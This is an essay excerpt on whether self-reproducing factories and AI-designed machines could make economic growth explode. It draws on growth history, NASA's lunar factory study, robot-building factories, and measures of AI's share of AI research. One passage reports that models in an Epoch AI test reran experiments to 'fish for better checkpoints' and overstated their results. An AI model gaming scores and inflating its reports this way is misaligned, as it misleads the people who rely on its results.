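Kremer also tested his theory on four regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. The Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then developed with little or no contact. If more people meant more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This is good evidence that population matters, though four regions are too few to show much about the exact shape of the curve.

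In 2020 David Roodman fitted a similar equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman treated this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, not as a forecast.

Ben Garfinkel criticised this approach in an essay the same year. The population figures from before about 1500 are mostly guesses, and the early income figures are worse. Garfinkel argued that without them, it is hard to distinguish thousands of years of smooth acceleration from slow growth with one big jump around the Industrial Revolution. Population and income data since the 1960s also fit the curve badly, because growth in both has slowed.

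Garfinkel's criticism weakens Kremer's and Roodman's equations more than it weakens the general point that growth rates can rise enormously. Growth today is clearly many times faster than it was in 1700, and British records of that change are fairly good. But economic history gives little help in predicting when growth rates will rise sharply again, or by how much.

### Does the past apply once factories can build workers?

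People who expect an industrial explosion argue that the British, Soviet and American evidence does not show what happens when factories can build the workers too, because every earlier machine needed somebody to run it. Garfinkel (2023) similarly argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that although technologies such as electricity and the computer transformed economies very gradually, AI could be revolutionary if it ends up replacing human labour.

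Several historical details are roughly what one would expect if labour had been the limit on industrial growth all along. Marx thought that a shortage of skilled people limited machine-making, and Soviet growth slowed as the supply of new workers ran out. China, which grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, had hundreds of millions of farm workers to draw on, as well as foreign technology to copy.

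There has already been a long period in which extra output produced extra workers. In Kremer's account, when a farming society produced more food, more children survived and grew up to work. This was normal until the last two centuries or so, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Even so, world population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year on average before then, because good land was scarce.

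European settlers in North America had plentiful land, which they took from the people already living there. Benjamin Franklin and later Thomas Malthus estimated that the settler population doubled about every 25 years, or grew by about 3 percent a year, which is roughly as fast as human biology allows. This suggests that an economy able to produce its own workers grows as fast as those workers can reproduce, unless something else runs short first. Robots could multiply much faster than people, since a factory takes a year or two to build and a worker takes about two decades to grow up. But a shortage of some other input could still limit their growth, as a shortage of land can limit a human population's.

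The reply is good because it explains why two centuries of machine tools did not produce explosive growth, while allowing that such growth is possible. But the Victorian and Soviet experience remains relevant until machines can do every job in production. Arkwright's and Maudslay's machines each took over one kind of skilled work and left people to do the rest. On this evidence, another machine that did the same would add perhaps a percentage point to growth.

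### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will also bring gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It predicts that AI's economic effects will be as large as those of electricity but will take decades. The essay separates four stages: invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (people choosing the products) and diffusion (changes to organisations and laws). Different factors limit how fast each stage can proceed, and a breakthrough in AI methods does not remove the limits on the later stages.

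Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the main limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also distinguish between having access to a tool and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users were using one on any given day, though that figure has surely changed since. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a 2026 post on Lee Vinsel's blog, How to Think About Technology, found that people were still taking up generative AI in an ordinary, even boring, way that November.

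Their best recent evidence comes from software. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code and that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that a person is accountable for. If writing the code took no time and the other two parts took as long as before, each engineer could finish at most 50 percent more projects. Narayanan says the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved.

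People in an automated machine shop might likewise still choose what to build and take responsibility when it broke. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, suggests that new companies organised around AI from the start might need much less of this human judgement. Electrification partly supports Mounk, since the big gains came from buildings designed for electric motors, but those buildings took decades to become common, which supports Narayanan.

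In *The newsletter at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one of their essays as arguing that there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". That view is compatible with part of the threshold claim. Machines could take over the last jobs in production one at a time over many years, without anything dramatic happening in a laboratory, and factories would still be able to multiply without people in the end.

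The latest version of the argument is more guarded about AI that improves itself. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI could do this, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improving AI as an example. He does not expect self-improving AI to put everyone out of work suddenly, whatever companies achieve in the lab. But the exception matters here because machines that design better machines are half of the threshold claim. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the underlying disagreement as whether AI can become vastly more capable inside a laboratory or must learn from real-world use at each step.

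The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. theahura expects it will, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train AI on the recordings. That may work for many factory jobs. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI will one day have all these abilities and still expect the economy to take decades to use them. The speed of adoption is therefore a second disagreement, and perhaps the more important one for the next ten or twenty years. Mounk thinks the change could eventually be very large, but he recalls someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

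## Whether machines can reproduce without people

Whether factories could multiply without people depends on how much of itself a set of machines could make. Engineers call this closure, meaning the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-reproducing system supplies for itself.

### The last few percent

Suppose a 100-ton automated factory can build 95 tons of a copy of itself in a year. The other 5 tons have to come from outside suppliers, who can deliver 50 tons a year in total. Starting from one factory, the number doubles each year and reaches sixteen after four years. In the fifth year, the sixteen factories could build sixteen copies, but these would need 80 tons from outside. The suppliers can deliver only enough for ten, so from then on the number of factories grows by ten a year.

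| Closure | Outside supply per copy | Factories after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 tons | 26 | 76 | 176 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 32 | 264 | 764 |
| 100% | none | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

Raising closure from 95 to 99 percent allows the number of factories to double two more times before growth becomes linear again. If the outside supply grew by 3 percent a year, the number of factories would eventually grow by about 3 percent a year at either level of closure. Growth can be faster if the supply can expand quickly, which is why Binder argues that displaced workers could move to whatever tasks remained.

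Weight can be a misleading measure of closure. A robot's chips weigh very little, so a factory that made everything except chips might be over 99 percent closed by weight and still be unable to produce a working robot by itself.

Every tool also has parts of its own, which need further tools. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, say this chain ends only if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires half a new kind, the total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000. If each requires nine-tenths of a new kind, the total is 10,000, and if each requires one, the total grows without limit. World industry makes every kind of machine it uses, so the chain does end. But Freitas and Gilbreath add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient economy of machines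 could be.

### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Merkle's book describes a study that NASA held at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. According to the book, the study's leaders had planned to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted on including it, and four participants formed a team to design a self-replicating factory for the Moon. Frosch had said in a 1979 speech that the technology already existed and that development might take about a decade.

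The design starts with a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon. It spends a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across:

- Paving robots melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for the floor.
- Mining robots dig up more soil and carry it to the factory.
- Chemical processing sectors separate the soil into metals and other materials.
- Fabrication sectors cast these materials into parts and finish them with lasers.
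- Assembly sectors put the parts together into machines.
- A central computer runs the factory, and a roof of solar cells powers it.

The seed would then produce 100 tons of equipment a year, enough for one copy. The team chose the one-year replication time as a trial value, then checked that rough estimates of mass and power were consistent with it. After ten working years, annual doubling would give the equivalent of 512 seeds, with an output of about 51,000 tons a year. The study also gives a figure of a million tons after ten years, assuming that all the machines work together and each new one starts work as soon as it is ready.

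Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, which concluded that a factory could supply 90 to 96 percent of its own needs. Earth would supply the rest, nicknamed "vitamin parts", which would be light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The team's own calculation covered only chemical elements. They worked out how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to get every element in a kilogram of machinery, using three different recipes for the machinery.

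| Recipe | Elements | Soil per kilogram of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by American industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler list of materials in common use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory itself | 18 | 45 kg |

In each case, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil supplied over 90 percent of the material. Getting the rest required processing ten to a thousand times as much soil, because some elements are rare on the Moon. The team suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper.

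This is useful evidence about materials, but it does not show that machines could turn them into working parts. The estimate for electronics looks especially weak. The team allowed about three tons for equipment to make electronics, but one of ASML's most advanced machines for printing patterns on chips weighs about 150 tons, more than the entire seed. The storage estimate has held up much better. A description of the whole factory would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone, though writing an accurate description would be much harder than storing it.

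The team proposed that a computer with robot arms first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made modules, then do so from smaller components, and finally build the machines that make the components. NASA never funded the plan, so nobody found out at which step it would have stalled.

The problem also looks different on the Moon than it would on Earth. Industry on Earth can get each element from places where it is concentrated, and it already supplies itself with everything except human work. Freitas and Gilbreath also allowed for human work, noting that people could run the lunar factory by remote control or live in it and help it reproduce.

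### A printer that prints some of itself

The best-known later attempt is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. It builds objects, including the plastic parts of another RepRap, from layers of melted plastic. Early versions made about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts.

The half that RepRap can print consists of its simplest parts, so that share overstates how close it is to reproducing itself. Ellery's *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) lists what it cannot print: the metal rods that keep it rigid, the motors, the electronics and the sensors. Somebody has to buy these parts and assemble the machine.

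Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, thinks motors are the key to machines reproducing without people, because lathes, milling machines, pumps and printers are largely arrangements of motors. The Carleton group's first design used wires that contract when heated, but the rough printed plastic caused too much friction. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second. The group then printed the steel core of a conventional motor as a single piece, but the struts between its layers would let unwanted currents flow through it. The wire still had to be wound and the motor assembled separately.

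Electronics were harder still, because a modern chip plant costs around 10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. Ellery therefore ruled out such a plant for a self-replicating system and looked at older technology such as vacuum tubes. Ellery concluded that self-replicating machines were within reach, which seems optimistic because the group had not yet printed a complete motor. Simpler electronics might be enough for a basic lunar factory, but they would not help an industry run by AI, which needs very large numbers of advanced chips.

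### Robots that build robots in 2026

Fanuc has been trying to automate its own production for over forty years, and dates its first unmanned machining at night to 1980. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported the company's plans for a factory where robots would make other robots. The factory was to open with 100 supervisory staff. Within five years, it was to produce $300 million of goods a year with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce such a factory would normally need.

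Fanuc's site near Mount Fuji now includes factories for motors, controllers and robots, along with machining, die casting and painting, so the company makes more of its own parts than most manufacturers do. According to Fanuc, robots carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, the units that drive a robot's motors. Machines also take finished robots to a test area and test them. But people still work beside robots to assemble spindles, the rotating shafts that hold cutting tools. A machining factory that Fanuc opened in 2024 also automated some set-up work, such as changing the jaws that grip a part in a lathe.

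Some production lines run for weeks without anyone working on them, according to the trade site Industrial Automation India. People still design the systems, write programs, do preventive maintenance and supervise. FANUC America (2026) announced a $90 million building in Michigan for making robots and expects it to add 225 jobs, though some of these are presumably in engineering.

Fanuc also relies on outside suppliers. *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* (Chiang, 2026) reports that quarterly orders rose 37 percent to a record 281.9 billion yen, while higher costs and supply bottlenecks held back profits. Fanuc has thousands of robots at work in its own factories, but it still could not expand as fast as its customers wanted.

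Another Japanese company, Yaskawa, has AI-equipped robots assembling other AI-equipped robots in a factory that reached full operation in July. The robots can plan some of their movements and try again when something goes wrong. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that these retries raised the success rate for fastening screws from 99 percent to more than 99.9 percent. The figure comes from the company and covers only one task, but it measures work that the robots did.

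Humanoid makers have mostly published plans and capacities. The Chinese company UBTech began production in September at a factory in Liuzhou that it says can make a humanoid every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes UBTech's own robots stacking and unstacking pallets, loading and carrying goods alongside human staff. Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți* adds that final assembly uses robot arms, lifting aids and rotating workbenches. People still do part of that assembly, and robot arms help them drive the screws. So the humanoids mainly move materials, which is a small part of making a robot.

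The capacity figures also suggest that the factory runs for only about one human shift a day. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 210 eight-hour shifts. A line that ran day and night could make more than 50,000 a year. Gasgoo reports that UBTech sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, a pace that would use less than a fifth of the new factory's capacity. The American company Figure announced in 2025 that its humanoids would help to build more humanoids, but the announcement is not evidence of how much of the work they do.

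China also has "lights-out" factories, which can run in the dark because nobody works on the production line. The electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024. Xiaomi says it can operate around the clock and make 10 million phones a year. Engineers still maintain the factory, and the chips and screens come from other companies' plants, so a factory like this can still be far from closure even with hardly any workers on its line.

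The number of industrial robots in use worldwide rose 9 percent in 2025 to about 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed about 603,000 robots, up 11 percent, including 354,000 in China. These figures imply that roughly 180,000 old robots left service, so about three in ten new ones only offset these retirements.

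Chinese government figures are much higher. The Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc biến robot trở thành công nhân* (2026) gives China's output for January to July as 635,056 industrial robots, up 28.5 percent. That is more than the world installed in 2025, so the government probably counts a wider range of machines. Both sets of figures show robots spreading quickly, but neither measures self-reproduction. Car and electronics companies decide how many robots to buy, and people still do much of the work of making and installing them.

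### Chips, bearings, repairs and hands

Chips are the hardest product for a self-reproducing system to make for itself. Chip factories are already highly automated. Overhead carriers move silicon between machines, and workers rarely touch it, but skilled technicians install and repair the machines. ASML's most advanced lithography machines contain over 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers that use unusual equipment of their own. An automated economy would have to take over that entire supply chain.

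A stock of chips could postpone the problem. Because chips are small and light, people could keep making them while machines took over mining, steel and construction. The chip factories would correspond to the outside supplier in the example at the start of this section. Physical output could double several times, but computing power would grow only as fast as those factories did.

Precision parts are a milder case of the same difficulty. A robot's joints need bearings and gears with almost no play, and making them takes accurate grinding machines and instruments to check the results. Industry has solved this kind of problem before, by using early lathes to make parts for better ones. According to Freitas and Merkle, the roboticist Charles Rosen said in 1981 that a simple robot system might grow in the same way, although nobody had tried it.

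Repairs matter more as the time without people gets longer. Running a production line unattended for a few weeks shows that the machines are reliable, but a large factory takes a year or two to build and then has to work for years. If a plant has 1,000 machines that each break down once every 1,000 hours, one fails every hour on average. If robots can fix 95 percent of the faults, the plant still needs a person about every 20 hours, probably for the most unusual problems, and the repair robots will also break down.

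Dexterity is improving, and screws give some idea of how reliable machines must be for full automation. A UBTech humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, according to *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, another Vietnamese report. At Yaskawa's earlier success rate of 99 percent, about 20 screws in each humanoid would need correction, falling to two at 99.9 percent. For nine humanoids in ten to need no correction at all, the failure rate would have to be about one in 19,000. Replacing screws with parts that snap together could make this easier.

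*Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026), a Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times, describes two other limits. A malfunctioning humanoid could injure people nearby, and Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, runs for only about 90 minutes before it has to recharge. Neither seems likely to prevent closure. Injury is less of a concern in a factory without people, fixed robots can run on mains power, and UBTech advertises a humanoid that changes its own battery. Safety is a bigger obstacle during the transition, while people and robots share the factory floor.

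### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but cannot fully explain. Much manufacturing depends on it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

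Sometimes even the workers do not know why their method succeeds. In the 2000s, American nuclear weapons engineers tried to resume production of a secret material code-named Fogbank. They followed the old process closely, but the material did not come out right. They eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity that their modern cleaning process removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

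American Affairs' *The Long March of Process*, a review of Brian Potter's book *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025), concludes that production knowledge is hard to move and that people who lose it can recover it only by doing the work again. A company that transfers a process to a new factory has to adapt it to the site, which can be slow and expensive. The review's main example is the American power industry, where demand stopped growing and experienced workers retired. The industry now lacks power engineers, line workers and capacity to make transformers.

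This is a serious problem for machines that have to take over every step of production, but less so when they copy existing methods than when they change them. Under Intel's long-standing Copy Exactly! policy, a new chip factory reproduces a working one down to details that seem unimportant, because engineers cannot be sure which details matter. Automated factories could do the same. They would have more trouble following Binder's suggestion to return to older methods that used less equipment, because many of the people who knew how to run a 1947 steel mill have died.

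Capable AI could also learn much of this knowledge by itself. The Fogbank engineers found their impurity by analysis and experiment, and AI could presumably do the same, although some experiments would still take months. Robots have a large advantage over apprentices because once one robot has learned a task, its maker can copy the skill to thousands of others. There is some evidence that software can pick up tacit knowledge from records of people at work. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant trained on past conversations raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by about a third for new workers. The assistant appeared to spread the best agents' habits to the others.

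Repairs are harder to learn from recordings than customer-support conversations, which leave a complete written record. A video of a mechanic shows where the hands go but not how hard they press or what the mechanic feels. To learn repair work, robots would need touch and force sensors and a lot of practice on real machines, which is slower and more expensive than training on text.

The history of factory automation offers mixed evidence on whether machines can do without people. According to American Affairs, General Motors pursued full automation in the 1980s, while Toyota kept people more involved and got better results with less advanced equipment. Tesla also automated too much in 2018, as Elon Musk admitted. The robots in both cases mostly repeated fixed movements, so these failures are weaker evidence about robots that can notice an error and try again. They do show that experienced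 manufacturers can badly underestimate how much their workers contribute.

### AI working through human hands

AI could change physical production even without better robots. Forethought suggests that manual workers could wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch them work and advise them. AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate people on complicated projects. Studies that Forethought cites found that the best workers within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, which gives some idea of how much good instructions might raise output.

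This could help with several gaps in closure. A person with ordinary skills might replace a bearing or rewire a panel while AI identified the fault and explained each step. Recordings of the work could later help train robots for the same job. FANUC America is also working towards the reverse, in which people instruct the machines. *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026) describes AI that turns spoken commands into robot programs. That would reduce the need for programmers, although the announcement includes no measure of how well it works.

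Someone who has never welded will not make a sound weld just because an AI describes the correct movement. Forethought's figure for the best workers may also overstate the potential gain, since some of those workers' advantage comes from strength, practice and talent. AI guidance would probably help most with diagnosis and planning, and least with jobs that require manual skill.

If people still did the manual work, production would fall short of closure because workers, like NASA's vitamin parts, would be an input the factories couldn't make. If each new factory needed 200 people, a million available workers could staff 5,000 factories, and the next doubling would require another million. Halving the number of people per factory would allow one more doubling. To keep output doubling every year with the same workforce, robots would have to take over half of the remaining human work in each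 factory every year.

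## Whether machines can design their own means of production

Robots could take over every job in a factory and still only make copies of equipment that people had designed. For growth to accelerate, machines would also have to design better equipment. AI's own means of production are software and chips, and AI already does some of the design work on both.

AI's share of design work varies. Suppose a company needs a new gearbox for a machine. AI assists if an engineer designs the gearbox and uses AI to check the drawings. It optimises within a human plan if the engineer specifies the size, the load and a way to score designs, and AI searches for the design that scores best. It sets the plan if it works out that the machine needs a different kind of gearbox, or none at all, and decides how to test the replacement. The threshold claim requires machines that can set the plan.

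### How much of the work AI does at AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the code added per engineer each day had grown to more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution or give the share of this code that goes into use without human edits. Writing code is also different from deciding what it should do, so the 90 percent figure is little evidence of who makes that decision.

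Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a more direct measure, estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

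Anthropic's own models produced these ratings from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that the industry has no standard method. Even if the ratings are accurate, "leads" is a strong word for work that starts with a person's prompt. Most of it probably counts as optimising within a human plan.

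OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November report, estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

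Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) offers some of the most direct evidence on who comes up with the ideas for new AI models, based on what OpenAI's researchers recalled about two recent ones. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the people responsible for the main stage of training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

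These are a few people's recollections, published by the company that sells Codex, but they suggest that AI has begun to contribute to planning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers gave agents more of every kind of work between January and August, but high-level planning remained rare.

### Research with and without a score

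AI does best at research when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic asked nine agents to use a weak AI model to train a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the performance gap between the two kinds of training they closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97 percent of the gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and gave each agent a different starting direction. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its full-sized models, it found no clear improvement.

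Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar contest. Its agents had to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, starting from a script that took 3,290 steps. They beat this baseline, mostly by improving the method that adjusts the model during training. The agents knew from the start that a better method existed, which researchers usually don't know.

Epoch AI made the task harder by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training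 time it achieved 15 percent, and Sol seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a higher score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its result, so carrying out a known idea must also be difficult for them.

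The other careful test had no target score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

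The agents did all the engineering, which surprised the team. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand had expected errors the agents could not resolve. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same reasons as the human experts, the agents added caveats but kept the same approach.

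Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, also co-wrote the study. A different team might have chosen other questions, though that seems unlikely to have turned a review score of 1 into an acceptance. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving scores on known measures, the agents' weakness at open-ended research matters less.

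*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey, found that self-improving systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. The studies it covers do not establish that such improvement reliably speeds up.

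### More code than software

Code is only useful once somebody finishes a program and uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

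| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

The increase shrinks at every stage because people still have to review, combine and release the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. That is close to the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti assumed for tasks across the whole economy, so it supports the weak-link argument in the industry where AI has advanced furthest. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app stores they examined, but total use of new apps did not.

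The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, including the programs that train AI models. Internal software does not have to find customers, so less of the gain may be lost there. Still, if 17 times as much code produces only 1.3 times as many releases, Anthropic's 45-fold increase is not a good measure of how much faster the company improves Claude.

### Computing kernels and chips

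A kernel is a short program that controls how a chip carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. AI is well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check and time each version in seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to write variations of a program, runs each one, and then varies the best ones again. One of its kernels ran 23 percent faster than the previous version and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent, which implies that this kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

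AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when it was announced. In 2026 Nvidia researchers let an agent work for seven days on kernels for attention, a central operation in language models. The best kernel it produced was up to 3.5 percent faster than Nvidia's own library, which its engineers had spent years tuning. In all these cases people chose the program to improve and the test of success.

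The best-known system for chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which the company described in *Nature* in 2021. It places large blocks, mainly memory, on a chip one at a time. After placing the last block, it gets a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding, and it learns from many such attempts. Google said it could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as one that took engineers months. By 2024 Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips. In the latest, it laid out 25 blocks, with wires 6.2 percent shorter than in the engineers' versions.

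Other chip designers doubted that the method was better than existing software. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce it and found that older methods usually did as well or better. The Google researchers replied that the team had skipped training AlphaChip on other chips first and had used much less computing power. *Nature* investigated and did not retract the paper, but published an addendum to it. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but it does not show whether another program would have done better.

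This dispute matters less to the threshold claim than to the people involved, because the critics' preferred alternatives also place blocks automatically. A machine would do this part of the design either way, and people would still decide what the blocks were and what the chip was for.

AI has designed smaller circuits too. Nvidia trained a system to arrange the logic gates in adders, which are circuits that add numbers. One of the system's designs took up 25 percent less space than a standard tool's version at the same speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google's engineers checked the change and planned to include it in a later chip.

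### Whole processors, engines and robots

Some teams have tried to automate larger designs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the start-up Verkor used AI to design complete processors. The Dubai company LEAP 71 used its software to design a rocket engine. A group at MIT used a type of AI that generates images to reshape parts of a jumping robot.

| Design | What people specified | Result | Built and used? |
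|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences processor (2023) | Examples of correct inputs and outputs | About as fast as an Intel 486 from 1991 | Built, and ran the Linux operating system |
| Verkor processor (2026) | 219 words of requirements | About as fast as a 2011 laptop chip, in simulation | Not built |
| LEAP 71 rocket engine (2024) | Thrust, fuel and design rules | Worked at its first firing | Built and tested on the ground |
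| MIT jumping robot (2025) | The robot, its goal and which parts could change | Jumped 41 percent higher than the researchers' version | Built for the laboratory |

Verkor's agent went from written requirements to a finished processor layout in twelve hours. This is probably the closest example here of AI planning a piece of hardware, because the agent chose the processor's internal organisation. However, the layout uses a model of chip manufacturing made for university research, so no factory could produce it as it stands. The design also follows an existing public standard for what processors must do, and there were many earlier examples to learn from.

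LEAP 71's 3D-printed copper rocket engine is impressive because the company took less than two weeks to go from specification to manufacturing. But the software that designed it applies rules that the company's engineers wrote, and is closer to a very large spreadsheet than to a language model. Computers have long optimised individual parts. A NASA program evolved the shape of a small antenna by trial and error, and the antenna flew on three satellites in 2006.

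Machines are further from designing whole factories. BMW said in 2025 that digital copies of its car plants had cut the time needed to check whether a new model would fit along a production line from nearly four weeks to three days. It expected planning costs to fall by up to 30 percent. In January 2026 Siemens reported that PepsiCo had raised one site's output by 20 percent using a similar system, in which AI agents tried out changes. These figures come from companies with a reason to promote the technology. People also chose what the factories would make and approved the changes, so this is mostly assistance, with some optimisation.

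The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a broader measure, an index of paid freelance projects, including architecture and computer-aided design, in which human judges compare AI's work with a professional's. The newest models complete substantially more projects than earlier ones did. However, the judges assess the finished files, and a drawing that satisfies a client can still be difficult to manufacture.

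### Why physical design is slower

The obvious obstacle is the time it takes to build and test a prototype. Suppose a new machine tool needs three prototypes, and each takes two months to design and four to build and test. Development takes eighteen months. If AI did the design work instantly, development would still take twelve.

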